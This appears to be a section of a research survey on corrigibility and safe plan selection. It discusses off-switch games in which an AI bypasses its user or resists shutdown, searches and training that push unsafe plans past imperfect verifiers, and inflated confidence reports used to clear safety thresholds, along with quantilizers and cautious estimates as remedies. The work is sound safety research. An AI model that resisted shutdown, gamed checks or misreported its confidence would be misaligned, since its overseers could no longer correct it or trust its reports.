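A system that always obeys would avoid the problem of ignored orders, but people sometimes give bad orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow but should not let a child accidentally switch to manual driving.

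"Should Robots be Obedient?" studies a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. If its model of the human is correct, a robot that infers the human's preferences from the orders does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. Always obeying is the best policy only if the human always gives the best order. As the robot learns, it follows fewer orders, and eventually only the best ones. When the human makes many mistakes, the robot can gain more over always obeying, but it also learns the human's preferences more slowly.

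A robot with an incomplete model of what people want may disobey when it shouldn't. Suppose a delivery robot can take a route of 10, 20 or 30 km, and it assumes that people care only about a route's length. Its owner orders it to take the 20 km route because the other two pass a school. No preference for shorter or longer routes would make 20 km the best choice, so the robot never follows the order.

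In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too rarely, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a test for missing features:

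1. The robot obeys its first orders without question. In the simulation, there were ten.
2. For each of these orders, it infers the human's preferences from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action.
3. If it would nearly always have done so, it starts to use its own judgement. Otherwise, it keeps obeying.

The test works because a robot with a complete model can find preferences that explain almost any single order. A robot using the test performed better than one without it when their models were missing features, and equally well when their models were complete.

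Carey points out an error that this test would miss. Suppose a system records a good action and a bad one as the same action. As long as the human keeps choosing the good action, the system will predict the human's choices perfectly and pass the test. Once it acts on its own, it may choose the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, the system could ignore shutdown orders permanently.

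Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience.

### When both sides have private information

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an AI may have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational human who shares its goal.

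In their example, a user wants to delete some files. The user's computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only the user knows which. An AI assistant has code that works on only one of the two, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
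| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, for an average result of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new one, the user knows from a request which code the assistant has, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

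The assistant bypasses the user in this example because running old code on the new system does little harm. If that harm were 100 instead of 1, the assistant's best policy would be to shut itself down when it has old code and ask when it has new code, for an average of 1.25.

Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make all the decisions without any loss. An AI that knows everything its human supervisor knows therefore never needs to defer. This is a problem for the original proposal, because people most want to be able to shut down very capable systems, which may know far more than they do.

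Giving people more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks if the user knows only the first digit of the version number. If the user knows the full number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average result rises from 1 to 1.33. The AI may also defer less when it can send only limited messages, although an AI that can tell the user everything it has observed can always defer without loss.

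These results concern the best possible policies in a single round, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such situations occur in practice. They also warn that a payoff may not capture everything people care about, so a policy that maximises it by avoiding shutdown may still be undesirable.

### Other reasons to accept correction

*The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that AI agents in practice usually treat their goals as settled, in which case uncertainty gives them no reason to defer. It mentions the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to build agents with incomplete preferences. Such agents would not favour a longer run over a shorter one, so they would have no reason to resist shutdown even if they were certain of their goals.

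*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small set of separate safety goals, with formal definitions that cover keeping the off switch working, telling the truth and taking reversible actions. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes this framework as lexicographic, meaning that the goals are strictly ranked and no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one. The framework's proof of corrigibility does not depend on uncertainty about preferences.

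Christiano proposes training a system to do what its overseer would approve of, instead of what it thinks would best serve the overseer's long-term goals. He argues that a system does not need a very accurate model of someone's preferences to predict that they want it to turn off when they press the off button. Such a system could misunderstand much about human values and still shut down. But a sign error in its estimate of approval could make it resist shutdown, much like the faulty system in Carey's example.

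## Searching for plans that pass the threshold

A system that accepts correction can still get unsafe plans past a confidence threshold if it chooses which plans to submit. A planner compares many plans and proposes the one it rates best, which favours plans whose risk the score underestimates. A score that is accurate on ordinary actions can therefore be wrong about the actions the system picks.

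### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler describe the general problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose a company has to choose one of three projects. All three are worth zero, and the company's estimate of each has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average. With ten projects, it will be 1.54. If the company picks the project with the highest estimate, it should expect to be disappointed, even though none of its estimates is biased.

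Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let e be an option's estimated value and v its true value. Option a has the highest estimate, and option b is truly the best. Then

e(a) − v(a) ≥ e(a) − v(b) ≥ e(b) − v(b).

The first step holds because b is worth at least as much as a, and the second because a has the highest estimate. The right-hand side is the error for one fixed option, and that error averages zero. So the company's estimate for the option it chooses is, on average, either too high or exactly right.

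The effect is weaker when the options really differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the average disappointment is 0.54. The original article gave 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007. Errors shared by all the options also do less damage. If the company overestimates the oil in a field, every plan for developing that field looks better, so the error has less influence on which plan is chosen.

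A safety margin designed for a single option may be too small for the best-looking of several. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) points out that conventional confidence intervals are unreliable for an option chosen because it looked best. If the errors follow a bell curve, an option's true value has a 95% chance of being no more than 1.64 standard deviations below its estimate. For the best-looking of ten equally good options, that chance is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

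### When calibration survives a search

The estimates in these examples are unbiased, meaning their errors average to zero across cases with the same true value. Calibration instead requires the errors to average to zero across cases with the same level of confidence.

A perfectly calibrated score can stay calibrated under a simple search. Suppose that 99.99% of the plans with a safety score of 99.99% are safe. A planner draws many plans independently from the same source and takes the one with the highest score. It will propose plans with a score of 99.99% more often than if it drew only one, but 99.99% of those plans will still be safe, because the planner chose them by score alone.

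Smith and Winkler's remedy is to calibrate unbiased estimates by combining them with a prior. If the plans' true values and the estimation errors both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best guess of a plan's true value is half its estimate, so a plan estimated at 4 counts as 2. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the necessary probabilities should come from.

Calibration no longer protects the system if the planner also selects for something else, such as profit. Harmful plans may be more profitable because they leave out an expensive precaution. If so, among plans with the same safety score, the most profitable ones are more dangerous than the rest. Calibration can also fail if the search finds plans with scores so high that they rarely appeared in the test data, since nobody could check whether those scores were accurate.

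### One harmful plan in 1,000

Suppose a check blocks 999 of every 1,000 harmful plans, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it blocks n harmful plans in a row is 0.999^n.

| Harmful plans checked | Expected number that pass | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

How much this matters depends on how the planner chooses among approved plans. Suppose it considers a million plans, of which 10,000 are harmful, and the check approves all the harmless ones. About ten of the roughly 990,000 approved plans are then harmful. A planner that chose among them at random would pick a harmful one about once in 99,000 times. But if the harmful plans have higher expected reward than all the others, a planner that takes the approved plan with the highest expected reward will almost always pick a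 harmful one.

To keep the chance of any harmful plan passing at 1%, the check could miss only about one harmful plan in a million. By the rule of three, a developer would have to test it on three million harmful plans without a miss to establish that rate. If the planner considered ten times as many plans, the check's miss rate would have to be one-tenth as high.

In practice, many of the 10,000 plans may be variations on the same idea, so the check will tend to catch or miss them together. If it treated them all alike, the chance of a miss would stay at 0.1%. The search also has to come across the flaw. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that a system that picks the best of n samples can return only what its model produces, so its chance of finding a rare flaw depends on n and on how often the model produces that flaw.

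### More candidates, more missed dangers

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to move objects without breaking safety rules, such as not touching obstacles or human hands. At each decision, the robot's control model proposed several short sequences of movements. A verifier simulated each one and scored its safety and its progress on the task. The researchers deliberately made the verifier inaccurate, for example by adding errors of about 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects.

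One selection method worked like a confidence threshold. It discarded every candidate that the verifier predicted would break a rule, then chose the remaining candidate with the best progress score. On the same set of saved situations, it chose an unsafe action 95 times with five candidates and 161 times with 75. Part of this increase may come from situations in which none of the first five candidates passed, which the researchers left out of the five-candidate count. Khattar and colleagues conclude that no selection method based on the verifier's predictions can filter out the unsafe actions it predicts are safe.

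Searching still helped on average. In the main experiments, which weighed safety against progress instead of filtering plans, the robot broke a rule in 10.3% of episodes with one candidate and 9.1% with 75. With a perfect verifier and 75 candidates, it broke a rule in 4.5%, so the inaccurate verifiers achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement. Some tasks became much more dangerous with more candidates. When the robot had to put down a banana, violations rose from 40% of episodes with five candidates to 80% with 50. However, the researchers picked this task because it showed the effect clearly, and each figure comes from only ten episodes.

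### Training can reward overconfidence

Training is a search too, because it tries different behaviours and reinforces those that earn more reward. If a system earns reward for completing tasks and nothing for deferring, reporting higher confidence lets it complete more tasks and earn more reward. Training can therefore produce overconfident reports even if the system does not intend to deceive anyone.

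A proper scoring rule gives the best average score to an honest report, so it removes this incentive if the reward depends on nothing else. RLCR uses one such rule, the Brier score. Let p be the true probability that an action is safe, r the confidence the system reports, and k the weight of the Brier score in the reward. Reporting r instead of p then lowers the system's average reward by k(r − p)².

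Now suppose the system also gets an extra reward B whenever it acts, and it may act only if r reaches the threshold t. If p is below t, the system can earn B by reporting exactly t. This pays if

B > k(t − p)², which is the same as p > t − √(B/k).

If the threshold is 99.99% and B is only one ten-thousandth of k, overstating any confidence above 98.99% brings a net gain. An action that passes may then carry a risk of about 1%, which is 100 times the intended limit. To keep the risk within twice the limit, B could be at most one hundred-millionth of k.

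An AI's incentive to act does no harm if its expected reward for acting is negative whenever its confidence is below the threshold. The scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed for language-model tests meets this condition if a harmful action counts as a wrong answer and a deferral counts as an abstention.

However, the trainers must recognise harm. If they notice only one harmful action in ten and reward the other nine as successes, a threshold of 99.99% effectively becomes 99.9%, which allows ten times the intended risk.

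A common objection is that a misaligned system, one with goals its designers did not intend, would misreport its uncertainty to pursue those goals. Plaut agrees that such a system would probably do so and would avoid asking for help. But he proposes asking for help as part of training, which can continue after deployment, rather than as a way to monitor finished systems and catch misbehaviour. The aim is to make the system uncertain about its true objective so that it has a reason to ask.

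This reply is reasonable, but it means a threshold on reported confidence offers little protection if the training has failed. Developers would then need a check that does not rely on the system's own report, and a planner can search for plans that pass such a check when they should not.

### Quantilizers

One response is to limit how hard the system searches. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It works in four steps:

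1. Start with a trusted distribution over actions, for example the probability that a human would take each one.
2. Rank the actions by their estimated value.
3. Keep the best ones until their probabilities under the trusted distribution add up to a fraction q, such as 1%.
4. Draw one of these at random, in proportion to its original probability.

Discarding the other 99% of the distribution makes each remaining action at most 100 times as likely as before. In general, if D(a) is the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, a quantilizer takes that action with a probability of at most D(a)/q. For any cost that is never negative,

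expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution.

If a human would choose a catastrophic plan once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 1% will choose one at most once in 10,000 times. This limit does not depend on the score, so it holds even if the score ranks every catastrophic plan at the top. In that case, a planner that always takes the highest-scoring plan would choose a catastrophic one every time. Taylor also shows that quantilization is the best choice among strategies with the same limit on harm.

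The guarantee doesn't hold if the score can leave out unlimited benefits as well as harms (Carey 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*). Suppose 1% of human actions have a hidden harm of 100 and another 1% have a hidden benefit of 100. The average hidden effect is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 1% might choose only the harmful actions. This problem does not arise if the cost is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise.

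Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games in which the score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a system that maximised the score fell over instead of moving. Quantilizers did better than the maximising systems in all three games. A quantilizer with q = 1% did much better than plain imitation of human players in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

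Quantilizers are less useful than an unrestricted planner because they rarely choose anything that a human would be very unlikely to try. If only one human plan in a billion contains a cure for a disease, a quantilizer with q = 1% will find it at most once in ten million attempts. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) similarly points out that training methods that keep a system close to a reference policy limit how well the system can perform if that policy is not already good.

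The guarantee also doesn't ensure less risk than the trusted distribution carries, and small risks still add up over many decisions. In plans with several steps, the increase in risk can multiply from step to step. If a quantilizer with q = 10% makes a new draw at each step, a harmful sequence of six actions can become up to a million times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Drawing a whole plan at once keeps the factor at ten, but requires a trusted distribution over whole plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, with an assumption about how costs at different steps are related.

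### Limiting the search in language models

Many language-model systems use best-of-N, which generates N answers and returns the one with the highest learned score. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves limits on the loss that errors in the score can cause. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this loss is at most N × ε, where ε measures how often the score ranks two typical answers in the wrong order. If ε is 0.1%, the limit is 1% for ten answers but 100% for 1,000, which guarantees nothing.

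Their alternative draws at random from the best 1/M of the answers, as a quantilizer with q = 1/M would. The limit is then M × ε plus a term that shrinks as N grows. With M = 10, it stays near 1% however many answers the system generates. A smaller M protects better against errors but makes it harder to match a policy that often gives answers the model rarely produces. Sriraman and Block measure quality by how often an answer beats a typical one, so a rare disaster hardly affects their result. For catastrophes, Taylor's limit on expected cost is more relevant.

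Khattar and colleagues tried a softer rule, which chooses high-scoring candidates more often but doesn't always take the top one. With 75 candidates and a verifier that overestimated how strongly the robot's arm would respond, the best setting reduced violations from 9.5% to 7.2%. No setting was best for every kind of error.

### Worst-case estimates

The other main response is to keep searching but judge each plan by a cautious estimate of its value. Bengio and colleagues estimate harm cautiously by using the highest risk that any plausible theory predicts. For a plan's overall value, a designer can subtract a margin from the estimate that grows with its uncertainty.

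The margin has to grow with the number of plans. If the errors follow a bell curve, a margin of 1.64 standard deviations is enough for 95% confidence about one plan. To be 95% sure that none of 10,000 plans has an error larger than the margin, the designer needs about 4.4 standard deviations, and for a million plans about 5.3. The margin grows slowly because large errors are extremely rare under a bell curve. If the score is instead wildly wrong about one plan in 1,000, as in the earlier example, these margins don't provide that protection.

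This caution makes the system reject good plans that it knows little about. Suppose one plan is certain to be worth 1, and another has an estimated value of 10 with a standard deviation of 3. With a margin of 4.4 standard deviations, the second plan counts as −3.2, so the system chooses the first. The second plan may well be much better, but the system would need more evidence to choose it.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) apply the idea to best-of-N. They train a small network to predict the scoring model's internal activity on typical answers. Where the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unusual, so they lower its score. They argue that keeping the whole distribution of answers close to the original is too conservative, because it also rules out unusual answers that are better.

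In the main test, a small language model from 2024 solved school mathematics problems. With the ordinary score, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% when the system chose among 512 answers. With the deduction, accuracy at 512 answers was 81.1%. On a set of general reasoning problems, which the small network had not seen in training, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7% with the ordinary score. It fell less with the deduction, from 18.5% to 11.0%. The deduction relies on an estimate of uncertainty, so a search can also favour answers whose uncertainty the system underestimates.
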